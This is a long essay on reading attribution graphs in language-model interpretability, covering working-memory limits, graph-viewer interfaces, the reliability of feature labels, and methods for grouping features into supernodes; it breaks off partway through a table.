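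Researchers still dispute how many items working memory can hold and what causes the limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares Cowan's limit of four units with a rival theory's seven. Other researchers doubt that there is a fixed number of slots. On the resource theory, which *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts with the slot theory, people can hold any number of items, but each one becomes less precise as they add more. A reader trying to hold ten nodes in mind would then remember all ten vaguely, whereas the slot theory predicts that they would remember four clearly and the other six not at all. On either theory, a reader could not keep several hundred nodes clearly in mind.

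Graph readers are less limited than these numbers suggest, for two reasons. First, experts can fit more into each chunk. Cowan cites research in which strong chess players had larger chunks than weaker players but held no more of them. An analyst who has seen many circuits may likewise recognise a familiar arrangement of ten features as one chunk. Second, the graph stays on the screen. Cowan excludes tasks with a permanent display from his estimate because people can look again and refill their memory. The four-chunk limit therefore applies to what an analyst can think about at one moment, and the analyst can get through far more over an hour.

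### Relations that have to be considered together

Looking at a diagram again doesn't help if a question requires the reader to combine many facts at once. Graeme Halford and his team tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar charts of made-up data to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all of whom had experience with this kind of data. Participants had to choose the wording that correctly described an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. The interaction would be three-way if that difference between the flavours also depended on whether the cakes had icing.

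Halford's team tested the effect of the number of variables separately from the amount of material. Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars and a three-way interaction needed eight. They compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also had eight bars, and kept the amount of text similar. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. The team concluded that four interacting variables are about the most a person can process. Halford, Cowan and Andrews later proposed in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (2007) that this limit is related to the limit on memory.

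An attribution graph is easier to read than this in one respect. The edges into a node add up, so a reader can consider the inputs to a Texas feature one at a time. Reading a node with 20 inputs is tedious, but it doesn't require understanding a 20-way interaction.

Interactions come back when the reader asks what would happen if something changed, because a feature is only active above its threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature needs an input of more than 3, and it gets 2 from Texas features and 2 from "capital" features. It needs both, so removing Texas switches it off. If Dallas also has a direct edge that adds 1.5, removing Texas leaves 3.5 and the feature stays active. Texas then makes a difference only if "capital" is missing. The Dallas edge has reversed how the effect of Texas depends on "capital", which is a three-way interaction in a graph with four nodes. Predicting the result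 of a steering experiment in a real graph could easily involve more than four variables.

*Planning Following Stroke*, a study that applies Halford's theory to patients, describes two ways people get around the limit. Segmentation is splitting a task into steps and doing them in turn. Chunking is recoding several variables as one, as a speedometer does when it turns distance and time into the position of a needle. The drawback is that the driver can't tell from the needle how the speed would change if the same distance took longer. A supernode has the same drawback, since a reader who treats six Texas features as one box can't see how they affect one another.

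### Experiments on reading graphs

The usual drawing of a graph, with dots or boxes joined by lines, is called a node-link diagram. The main alternative is a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever two nodes are connected. Mohammad Ghoniem, Jean-Daniel Fekete and Philippe Castagliola compared them in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (2004). Their 36 participants performed seven tasks on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities. The tasks included estimating the number of nodes, finding the most connected node, checking whether two nodes were linked, and finding a path between two nodes.

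Above 20 nodes, the matrix gave better results on most tasks, but node-link diagrams were better for finding paths. A matrix has no crossing lines, so readers can check for a particular link by looking up one cell, however dense the graph is. To follow a path, though, they have to find a mark in one row, jump to the row of the node it points to, and remember the way back. Circuit analysts mostly trace paths, so the experiment supports drawing attribution graphs as node-link diagrams. It also suggests adding a matrix as a second view for questions such as which features feed a particular node.

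How a graph is drawn also affects how well people read it. In *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997), Helen Purchase gave people different drawings of the same graph and measured their speed and errors on questions about its structure. She varied edge crossings, bends in the edges, symmetry, the angles between edges, and how closely the drawing followed a grid. Crossings had by far the largest effect. Fewer bends and more symmetry helped somewhat, and she found no significant effect for angles or grid alignment.

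This is a problem for large attribution graphs, where crossings are hard to avoid. A graph with 20,000 edges has about 200 million pairs of edges, so if only one pair in a thousand crossed, the drawing would have 200,000 crossings. The software has little freedom to reduce crossings by moving nodes, because their positions carry information. Anthropic's viewer, for example, arranges the prompt's tokens from left to right and the model's layers from bottom to top.

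Speed and errors can miss a difference between two drawings if readers make up for the worse one by trying harder. In *Measuring Effectiveness of Graph Visualizations* (2009), Weidong Huang, Peter Eades and Seok-Hee Hong therefore added people's own ratings of their mental effort. They combined the three measures into one score for efficiency,

E = (z(accuracy) − z(effort) − z(time)) / √3,

where each z is the distance from the average, in standard deviations. If two drawings lead to average accuracy and average times, but one takes a standard deviation more effort than average and the other a standard deviation less, they score −0.58 and +0.58. For analysts who read graphs for hours, the difference in effort could matter a good deal, although a test of a few minutes would show equal performance.

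In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020), Vahan Yoghourdjian, Yalong Yang and colleagues tested how large node-link diagrams can get before people can no longer use them. Participants looked for the shortest path between two nodes in networks of varying density with 25 to 175 nodes. The researchers measured accuracy, response time, brain activity, pupil size and heart rate. People had significant difficulty with dense networks of more than 50 nodes and sparse networks of more than 100. Cognitive load rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because participants had given up. Features of the whole drawing, such as its size and the number of line crossings, generally affected difficulty more than features of the path itself.

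### How attribution graphs compare

Most pruned attribution graphs are well beyond these sizes. The hand-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues examined had about 585 features after pruning, more than three times the 175 nodes in the largest network of the 2020 experiment. The gap in edges is wider. A 175-node network can have at most 15,225 edges, and pruned attribution graphs often have tens of thousands. Only small examples are within the tested range, such as the acronym graph, which has 55 nodes at the default setting. People began to struggle with dense networks at about that size.

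Some people may still be able to understand an attribution graph of more than 100 nodes, because analysts have several advantages over the participants in these experiments. The nodes in the experiments stood for nothing or had labels that only identified them, but a label such as "Texas" helps an analyst predict the neighboring nodes and group nodes into chunks. The experimental tasks were also short, whereas an analyst may spend an hour on one graph and return to it the next day. Analysts usually know a lot about language models, while participants in studies like these are often students or other people with no special knowledge of the graph.

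Other differences make the analyst's task harder. Links in these experiments were either present or absent, whereas attribution edges vary in strength and sign, and the shortest path through the graph may be one of the least important. An analyst also has to work out what each node means before tracing a path, which may take minutes, while the participants could start tracing at once. Finally, a participant's shortest path could be checked, but an analyst has no known correct answer against which to check an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

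The experiments show that a drawing of the whole graph is of little use for following paths once the graph has a few hundred nodes, so the reader needs software that shows a small part at a time. They don't set a maximum size for understanding.

### Anthropic's viewer

Ameisen and colleagues designed their viewer to let people trace important paths, return to nodes they have already explored, and see information about a feature only when they need it. The circuit-tracing library of Hanna and colleagues uses the same interface, which has four panes. The first shows the whole pruned graph, with a control for pruning it further. The second lists the selected node's strongest connections, the third describes the selected feature, and the fourth holds the subgraph that the analyst is building.

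**Tracing from a node.** People in the experiments found it very hard to follow lines. With the second pane, the analyst can click on a node to list its neighbours instead of following a line through thousands of crossings. This segmentation works because a node's inputs add together, so the analyst can judge each edge separately. But each list covers only one step, so after six clicks the analyst has to remember how six lists fit together.

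An analyst can pin important nodes to a subgraph in the fourth pane instead of having to remember them. Each pinned node appears with its label and its weighted edges to the other pinned nodes. The analyst can also group pinned nodes into a supernode with its own label.

The saved Dallas graph of Hanna and colleagues has 26 pinned nodes. Grouping 19 of them into five supernodes leaves the reader with 12 items. In a second graph, for the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), grouping reduces 33 pinned nodes to eight items, and one supernode for Spanish and other non-English text holds 13 features. Both totals are still above four, but people can easily read diagrams of this size, and they don't have to keep every item in mind at once.

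The subgraph makes it easy to forget the nodes the analyst didn't pin. Halford gave a similar warning about industrial workers in a university press release (UQ News, 2005). He said that workers who face too many variables may fall back on a simplified version of the task that ignores some of its aspects, and so make the wrong decision. He thought the danger was greatest under time pressure and in unusual circumstances. A circuit analyst simplifies on purpose and can still see the full graph in the first pane. But once the analyst has a convincing explanation from the subgraph, little in the interface prompts them to check whether an unpinned node contradicts it.

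The viewer shows a feature's text examples only when the analyst selects that feature. This reduces the load from presentation, since a few hundred features with 20 examples each add up to thousands of examples. However, the third pane holds one feature at a time, so an analyst checking whether two features respond to the same thing has to remember the first while reading about the second. Melissa Wessel, a volunteer, has since built a separate tool that shows two features side by side. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes this tool and several other community projects.

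For some features, a picture can replace the examples. To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because the sum is constant along a diagonal. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 appears as a regular pattern of dots. Within two-digit addition, the plot describes the feature completely, and the reader can take it in at a glance as a single object. This works because addition problems have only two variables, whereas the sentences in which a feature for Texas law might be active vary in too many ways to plot on a grid.

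### What Neuronpedia added

Neuronpedia, which hosts a public version of the viewer, has added functions since mid-2025. The earliest concerned labels and sharing.

The platform uses a language model to label features automatically, and the older labels were often too long for a crowded screen. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a new method that shortened one feature's 23-word description to "sounds". Readers can see these labels by moving the mouse over a node, without opening the feature. The method also uses the tokens that follow a feature's strongest activity, and it can produce labels such as "say 8" for a feature that the old method had labeled "citation numbers". Lin concedes that the shorter labels may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, although he had found no example of this.

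**Saving and sharing.** An analyst can save a subgraph or send it to a colleague as a link. In the circuit-tracing library, the link contains the pinned nodes, the groups and their names, so software can read the groups from it and use them in a steering experiment. A second reader can then start from 12 labelled items instead of several hundred unlabelled ones, but also inherits the first analyst's choices, and the link doesn't include the reasons for them. The second reader would have to start from the unannotated graph to check whether the two analysts agree.

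**Steering from the graph.** Since August 2025, readers have been able to steer a node or supernode from the same screen as the graph. They can also search for a feature that isn't in the graph, such as one for California, and switch it on. To predict what happens when the Texas features are turned down, a reader would have to combine the effects of many paths and thresholds, which is the kind of reasoning Halford's participants found impossible. With steering, the reader can run the model and see the result instead.

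Hanna and colleagues did this in code for the Spanish prompt. They set the Spanish features to −2 times their normal activity at every position while the model wrote a continuation, and the output changed from Spanish to English. A result like this shows that the group matters for the choice of language, but a reader can get it without knowing why. They could try one group after another until the output changed, without following the circuit at all.

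**Scrolling for long prompts.** With one column per token, a long prompt squeezes the nodes so close together that the right one is hard to click. Lin added a button for prompts of more than 16 tokens that spreads the columns and lets the reader scroll sideways. He describes it as a first step towards handling hundreds or thousands of tokens. At the time, the platform accepted at most 64 tokens for the new Qwen3-4B model. Scrolling makes individual nodes easier to find, but it moves part of the graph off the screen. If a feature near the end of a 60-token prompt gets its main input from the third token, the reader may not be able to see both ends of the edge at once and has to remember one.

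**Attention nodes.** Standard attribution graphs can't show why the model attends to "Sally" after a second "Aunt". In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced graphs that include attention, based on work by the research group OpenMOSS. They are available for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Triangles represent attention features, and circles represent ordinary features. Selecting a triangle lists the features that caused the model to attend from one position to another, both singly and in pairs. Each pair consists of one feature from each of the two positions.

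The pairs fill a gap, but they are harder to read than ordinary edges. Attention multiplies the two features' activities, so if either is zero, the pair contributes nothing. This makes each pair a two-way interaction, and the reader can't judge one feature without the other. If the attention feature then acts together with a third feature to push a later one over its threshold, the reader has to consider three variables together. More complete graphs will therefore tend to be harder to read at each step, as well as having more nodes.

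### Whether the interfaces help

The publications that introduced these tools don't measure whether the tools help readers understand a graph better. Hanna and colleagues demonstrate their library with two case studies, Dallas and the Spanish prompt, which they worked through themselves. Both reproduce findings that Anthropic had already published, so they knew what they were looking for. The studies show that an expert can use the interface to find a known circuit, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one.

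In a Neuronpedia post, Lin counted almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June 2025. People evidently find graphs easy to make, but the total doesn't show how many anyone read to the end, or whether the readers drew the right conclusions.

The psychology gives good reasons to expect some benefit, since lists of neighbours let readers avoid a task that people do badly and pinned nodes leave them less to remember. The size of the benefit is unknown, as is which functions matter most. A simple experiment would be to give analysts of similar experience the same graphs, with and without the subgraph pane, and compare their time, effort and accuracy.

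Analysts' own impressions would be a poor guide to how well they understand a graph. In the 2020 experiment, measured load fell on the hardest graphs, probably because people had stopped trying, so a task can feel easier once someone has given up on it. UQ News reports that the confidence of Halford's participants fell along with their performance, so they did notice their difficulty. A circuit analyst might not, because the interface turns several hundred nodes into a dozen labelled boxes that are easy to follow even if they are wrong.

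## How far feature labels can be trusted

An analyst who follows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" is reading labels. The graph itself contains only numbered features, and a person or a language model has to decide what each one stands for. A path can look just as sensible when one of its labels is wrong.

### What a label rests on

A feature's label is based mainly on the text snippets that activate it most, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Anthropic's viewer also shows snippets that activate the feature less, down to almost zero, because a feature may respond to something broader when it is only weakly active.

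Snippets are usually enough to label input features, which respond to particular words. If the highlighted word is "digital" in every snippet, the label is fairly clear. Snippets can be puzzling for output features, or "say X" features, which promote particular words. A "say Austin" feature may be active on the word "is", for example, but the list of tokens it promotes provides the missing information.

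The abstract features in the middle layers are the hardest to label. Their snippets often have several things in common, and the feature could be responding to any of them. The list of promoted tokens also helps less, because a middle-layer feature acts largely through later features. The remaining evidence comes from neighbouring features, which need labels themselves.

Even an output feature can be misleading when seen on only one prompt. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature in the Dallas graph that is weakly active, at 3.6, on the final "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. They ran the model on five related prompts and found the feature active on "the" and "as" too, most strongly, at about 63, on a "the" just before "capital". They concluded that it promotes the word "capital".

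### What addition revealed

Analysts normally have nothing to check a label against. Addition is an exception, because Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. When they compared these plots with the labels they had given from text snippets, they found numerous mistakes. For example, a feature they had labelled "sum ends in 5" was in fact active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

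This mistake is easy to make because a number ending in 5 follows whenever the feature is active in the snippets, so both labels fit. But of the 10,000 problems, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and only 200 add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, or 100 if the order matters. Someone using the wrong label would therefore expect the feature to be active on at least 800 problems where it is not.

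An analyst who labels a "_6 + _9" feature as the sum also hides a step in the calculation, by mistaking an intermediate step for the result. Suppose a "sum is 5" feature took its input directly from the two digits. The inputs from each digit would add up, so the problems 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would together give the feature the same input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which have the same digits in the same places. If both problems in the first pair passed the feature's threshold, at least one in the second pair would too, and the feature would be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs of digits.

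Ameisen and colleagues also struggled to use the snippets to distinguish features that respond to roughly the same sums at different levels of precision. In the snippets, some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but only because those inputs were common in the dataset.

Nobody can draw such a plot for refusals. Suppose every snippet for a feature is a request for malware that the model declined. The feature might respond to malware or to harmful requests in general, or it might be a late step that prepares the words of a refusal. As in the "_6 + _9" problem, the input and its usual result always appear together. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling to be much worse here than in addition, since a model can have dozens of slightly different refusal features. They suspect a label like "harmful request" lumps together features that do different jobs at different depths.

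### Scoring a label by prediction

Researchers can test whether a label predicts a feature's activity even without a plot. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automatic way to do this and applied it to neurons.

1. **Explain.** A language model reads texts marked with the neuron's activity at each token and writes a label.
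2. **Simulate.** A language model that has only the label and some texts predicts the activity at each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explainer might label this feature "the word 'stop'", and the test might consist of two short texts, "don't stop now" and "the bus stop".

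| | don't | stop | now | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The actual values average 1.67 and the predicted ones 3.33. Multiplying the two deviations from average at each token and adding up the products gives 66.7. The squared deviations add up to 83.3 for the actual values and 133.3 for the predicted ones, so the correlation is 66.7 / √(83.3 × 133.3) = 0.63. If the test had included only the first text, the same label would have scored 1.

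A weakness of this method is that the test texts seldom expose a label that is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that Bills and colleagues scored each label on only ten texts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

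### What a high score leaves open

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter summary of the same work, reports that GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and human labels were better than GPT-4's.

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on new sentences. Only 64% of the words that fit a label activated its neuron, and the label covered only 50% of the words that activated it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not in a sentence about Thursday. Within this group, labels with higher scores were no more accurate than the rest.

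A label can also accurately predict when a neuron is active without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI notes that a neuron active on full stops might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. The simulated activity would be the same in both cases. When Huang and colleagues replaced neurons' activity with values from other prompts, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. They tested single neurons in an old model, and such neurons are often polysemantic, so labels for transcoder features should do better. But the flaw in the test texts applies to those features too.

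Another reason for doubt is that labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the feature. This test takes less compute than simulation, and its results correlate with simulation scores. In many settings, especially with larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. When the researchers gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each input token, the scores fell to near chance.

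The labels for the random copies may well have been correct. Features in those copies tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe, and even a random network passes on information about which token it received. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore don't rule out that trained models have better features, only that the average score shows the difference. This is less of a problem for attribution graphs, because pruning keeps features that influence the output. But if easy, single-token features raise the average score, a high average is weak evidence that the labels of abstract features in the middle of a graph are correct.

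Labels can also depend on which texts the labeller sees. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, an early Google language model. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Part of the reason is that each dataset covers a narrow range of language and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences from one dataset that most activate a neuron tend to resemble one another.

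The problem persists even though researchers now have better units than BERT's neurons and Anthropic draws its snippets from several collections of text and chat. Ameisen and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they thought that an addition feature responded to a few inputs only because those inputs were common in the data.

### Whether two people give the same label

If two analysts label a feature differently, at least one label is incomplete. Circuit analysis depends heavily on labels, yet there is surprisingly little evidence on how often analysts' labels differ, and most of it comes from tasks easier than writing a label.

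People agree fairly well when they judge a label someone else wrote. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of interpretations for 40 features, and their ratings were within one point of each other for 92.5% of the features. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.84. When they had to choose a category for each feature, they agreed on 70%, with a kappa of 0.58. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used no labels and asked people to spot the text that didn't belong with a feature's other examples. Across 40 features, two people's success rates had a correlation of 0.87, so they tended to find the same features easy or hard, though they might still have described an easy feature differently.

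Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. In the BERT study, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. They disagreed about whether there was a pattern for only 2 of 25 neurons, compared with 11 of 29 random sets. But these neurons' patterns changed with the dataset, so the same sentences had misled both annotators.

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a feature that a person had labelled as verbs related to the body and a language model had labelled as words for physical actions involving force or effort. The paper itself reads the top examples as showing that the feature responds to verbs that take a body part as an object or other argument. The language model's label fits "she dragged the crate" but hardly fits "she closed her eyes", while the paper's description fits only the second sentence.

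Short labels can hide such differences. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features with human labels, which averaged three words. Annotators used "plural nouns" for features in 18 layers across two models. Picking out one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information, but a label supplied only 6.65, so a reader still has to choose among roughly seven features from the label alone. Annotators added notes to 70 features, and over half of those notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "sometimes", which a three-word label leaves out.

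More raters would help with careless errors. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to say whether images showed a given concept, and the workers were wrong about 13% of the time even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. The researchers reduced these errors by combining several ratings for each image. Combining ratings wouldn't help if misleading examples caused every rater to make the same mistake.

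### When an imperfect label is good enough

Ameisen and colleagues reply that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in their graphs, and that they can check this structure by steering. Birardi and Paulo's results support this. When they swapped entities by steering automatically labelled groups of features, the model's answer changed to match for 73% of swaps between states, 78% for characters and their authors, 42% for products and their makers, and 19% for paintings and their painters. Steering random features worked far less often. The rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair. Still, the labels for states and authors must have been roughly right for the swaps to work so often.

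Steering is a good check on what a feature does to the output. If an analyst labelled the late Dallas feature "say Austin" when it makes "Austin" less likely, strengthening the feature would reveal the error. Ameisen and colleagues admit that the check is coarser than the graph, because they usually steer several features at once and look only at the direction of the effect. A group of features can therefore pass even if some of its labels are wrong.

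Steering is much less useful for finding out what activates a feature. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "_6 + _9" features on 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. One would expect this result whether the features detect a 6 and a 9 or represent a sum ending in 5. To distinguish the two labels, an analyst needs to check the features on a different problem, such as 37 + 58. This sum is also 95, so a "sum ends in 5" feature would be active but a "_6 + _9" feature would not.

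An experiment can support a claim about one prompt, such as that the model reached "Austin" through a representation of Texas, if rival feature labels predict different results. It doesn't establish that the labels are right for prompts nobody has tried. Suppose a model refuses to write malware, but writes it when an analyst suppresses a group of features labelled "harmful request". The group evidently contributed to the refusal, but it may respond only to requests for malware. To find out whether it is also active on a request for help with poisoning someone, the analyst has to test the model on such a request.

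## Grouping features into supernodes

Grouping features wrongly can be more serious than mislabeling one feature, because it can hide a whole step of the computation. The reader of a finished diagram sees only the groups and the arrows between them. If an analyst puts the Dallas and Texas features into one group, the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin disappears, even if every feature is labeled correctly.

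### What analysts put together

Ameisen and colleagues group features that resemble one another in at least one of these ways:

- they are active in similar contexts
- they have similar links to input words or similar effects on the output
- they have similar edges in the graph.

The relevant kind of similarity between features depends on the claim the analyst wants to make. The researchers also generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

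Their example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters on this prompt. The three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one.

The right group depends on the prompt and on the analyst's question about it. Merging these three features would be a mistake if the analyst wanted to know whether the model treats "Digital" in a company's name differently from "digital" in ordinary text, because it would hide the differences that serve as evidence. On a prompt about digital and film cameras, the word's meaning would matter rather than its first letter.

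The criteria can also conflict. The late Dallas feature that is typically active just before "Austin" makes "Austin" less likely, so grouping by context would put it with the "say Austin" features, but grouping by effect would not. In a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues grouped together features for "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities. They also included a feature that is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", because part of what it responds to is relevant to the prompt.

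An automatic rule would have to settle such conflicts differently from case to case, which may be why early attempts failed. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by the weights with which they write to the model and by their connections in the graph, but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure the quality of their own groups, and left readers to judge whether the groups made sense.

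Grouping features by hand probably loses information, as the researchers concede. It also makes prompts hard to compare, because a dictionary often splits one concept into many narrow features. Different features may be active on different prompts, so an analyst has to rebuild the group for that concept each time.

### Clustering by inputs and outputs

*ADAG*, published in April 2026, describes a way to group features by what they do across a set of related prompts. The researchers used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as features, but the method also works with other units.

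Text examples show an analyst the words around the point where a feature is active. That can be misleading if the feature depends on much earlier words or affects much later ones. When the researchers tested 128 random neurons from each layer, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. They therefore describe each feature by an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt:

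- The **input profile** gives the contribution of each prompt token to the feature's activity. For token i it is xᵢ × ∂m/∂xᵢ, where m is the feature's activity and xᵢ is the token's representation at the start of the model.
- The **output profile** gives the feature's contribution to the score of each candidate next token. For candidate j it is m × ∂yⱼ/∂m, where yⱼ is the candidate's score.

The derivatives measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. A feature for Dallas might have a large input value for "Dallas", small ones for the other words, and positive output values for "Austin" and "Texas". The software then groups the features in four steps.

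1. **Compare the profiles.** For each pair of features, compute the cosine similarity of the input profiles and of the output profiles. It is 1 if two profiles have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
2. **Combine the two similarities.** Replace negative values with 0 and take the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), or 0 if both are 0.
3. **Average over prompts.** Use only the prompts on which both features are in the graph.
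4. **Cluster.** Spectral clustering treats the features as a network with strong links between similar ones, and divides it where the links are weak. The researcher chooses the number of groups.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two features respond to the same words, with an input similarity of 0.9, but one raises the score of "Austin" and the other lowers it, giving them an output similarity of −0.5. An ordinary average would be 0.2, which still counts as a weak link, while the harmonic mean is 0. If the output similarity were 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.5 and the harmonic mean 0.18.

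The researchers compared this method with alternatives on questions about state capitals. The table shows some of the results for 64 groups.

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
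| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Variation in group size is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it is 0 when all groups are the same size. The silhouette score is near 1 if features are much closer to their own group than to any other, and near 0 if the groups overlap. The last column counts pairs of features in the same group that push every candidate token in opposite directions. Normalising corrects for some features having stronger links overall than others.

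The chosen method gives groups of similar size and almost never puts features with opposite effects in the same group. But its silhouette score of 0.19 is low, so many features are nearly as close to a neighbouring group as to their own. Many of the boundaries between groups could therefore have been drawn differently.

The number of groups also matters, and the researchers set it by hand at 64 for the capitals, 20 for a set of medical prompts and 256 for addition. With 64, many groups combine a state with one of its cities. There is a "Dallas Texas" group but none for Texas alone, whereas an earlier hand grouping of the same model's neurons kept Dallas and Texas apart. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This confirms that the group affects which state's capital the model names, but it can't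 show that the model went from Dallas to Texas in a separate step. More groups might separate the two, but an analyst who didn't already expect that step would have little reason to try more.

### Describing and steering the clusters

In *ADAG*, a language model writes one description of each group's input profile and another of its output profile. Each description is scored by how well a model can predict the profile from it, much as in the explain-and-simulate test for single features. The researchers also had an expert describe eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. The expert and the language model had similar average scores on inputs (0.779 and 0.774), but the language model scored higher on outputs (0.812, compared with 0.648 for the expert).

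The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers kept whichever of its 20 descriptions for each group got the highest score, using the same score as in the comparison. The expert did better on the inputs of "say Austin" (0.665 to the model's 0.437), while the model did better on the outputs of "state" (0.810 to the expert's 0.477). The study suggests that language models can match a person at this task, but eight groups and one expert are too few to show how reliably.

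Some descriptions of the automatic groups are odd. For example, the input description of the "Dallas Texas" group lists "hard drinks" as a location. Another model condenses the descriptions into a short label, which can change even when the group doesn't. One group has the label "western state capitals" in one of the paper's tables and "Montana capitals" in another.

The medical prompts were a more practical test. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes responded to a particular message with dangerous advice about medication, and the researchers traced over 150 rewordings of that message. They then switched off a group of features whose label mentioned redirecting the user to safety, and dangerous answers to the original message went from a minority to a large majority. Doubling the activity of a different group had a similar effect. Automatic grouping therefore found groups that strongly influence a safety-relevant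 behaviour.

But two groups had the opposite effect from what their labels implied. Switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" stopped the dangerous answers altogether, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" made them more common. An overseer who used the labels to choose which groups to suppress could have made the model more dangerous. Switching off another group also stopped the dangerous answers, but the researchers think that group handles instruction-following in general. The paper calls it "urgent medication reminders" in one place and "medical pronouns" in another.

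On addition, the method found groups with sensible labels such as "sums near 42", but neither switching off nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer to 18 + 24. The groups may still contribute to the answer, since a model can reach the same sum by several parallel routes, but steering them one at a time couldn't confirm that they do.

### Grouping by responses to test prompts

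Birardi and Paulo introduced a different approach, called probe prompting, in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their software checks where each feature is active in a few short prompts written for the purpose, and groups the features accordingly.

1. **Select features.** Keep the most influential features that together make up 95% of the total influence.
2. **Write the probes.** A language model lists the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short prompts about them with similar grammar. Probes for the Dallas prompt include "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
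3. **Record the responses.** Measure where each feature peaks on each probe and how concentrated its activity is. Seven summary numbers make up the feature's activation signature.
4. **Assign a role.** Apply the rules in the table in order, and stop at the first that fits.
5. **Name and merge.** Put features with the same role and name into one group, and leave out those whose role or name is consistent on fewer than 60% of the probes.

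| Order | Role | Typical behaviour | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
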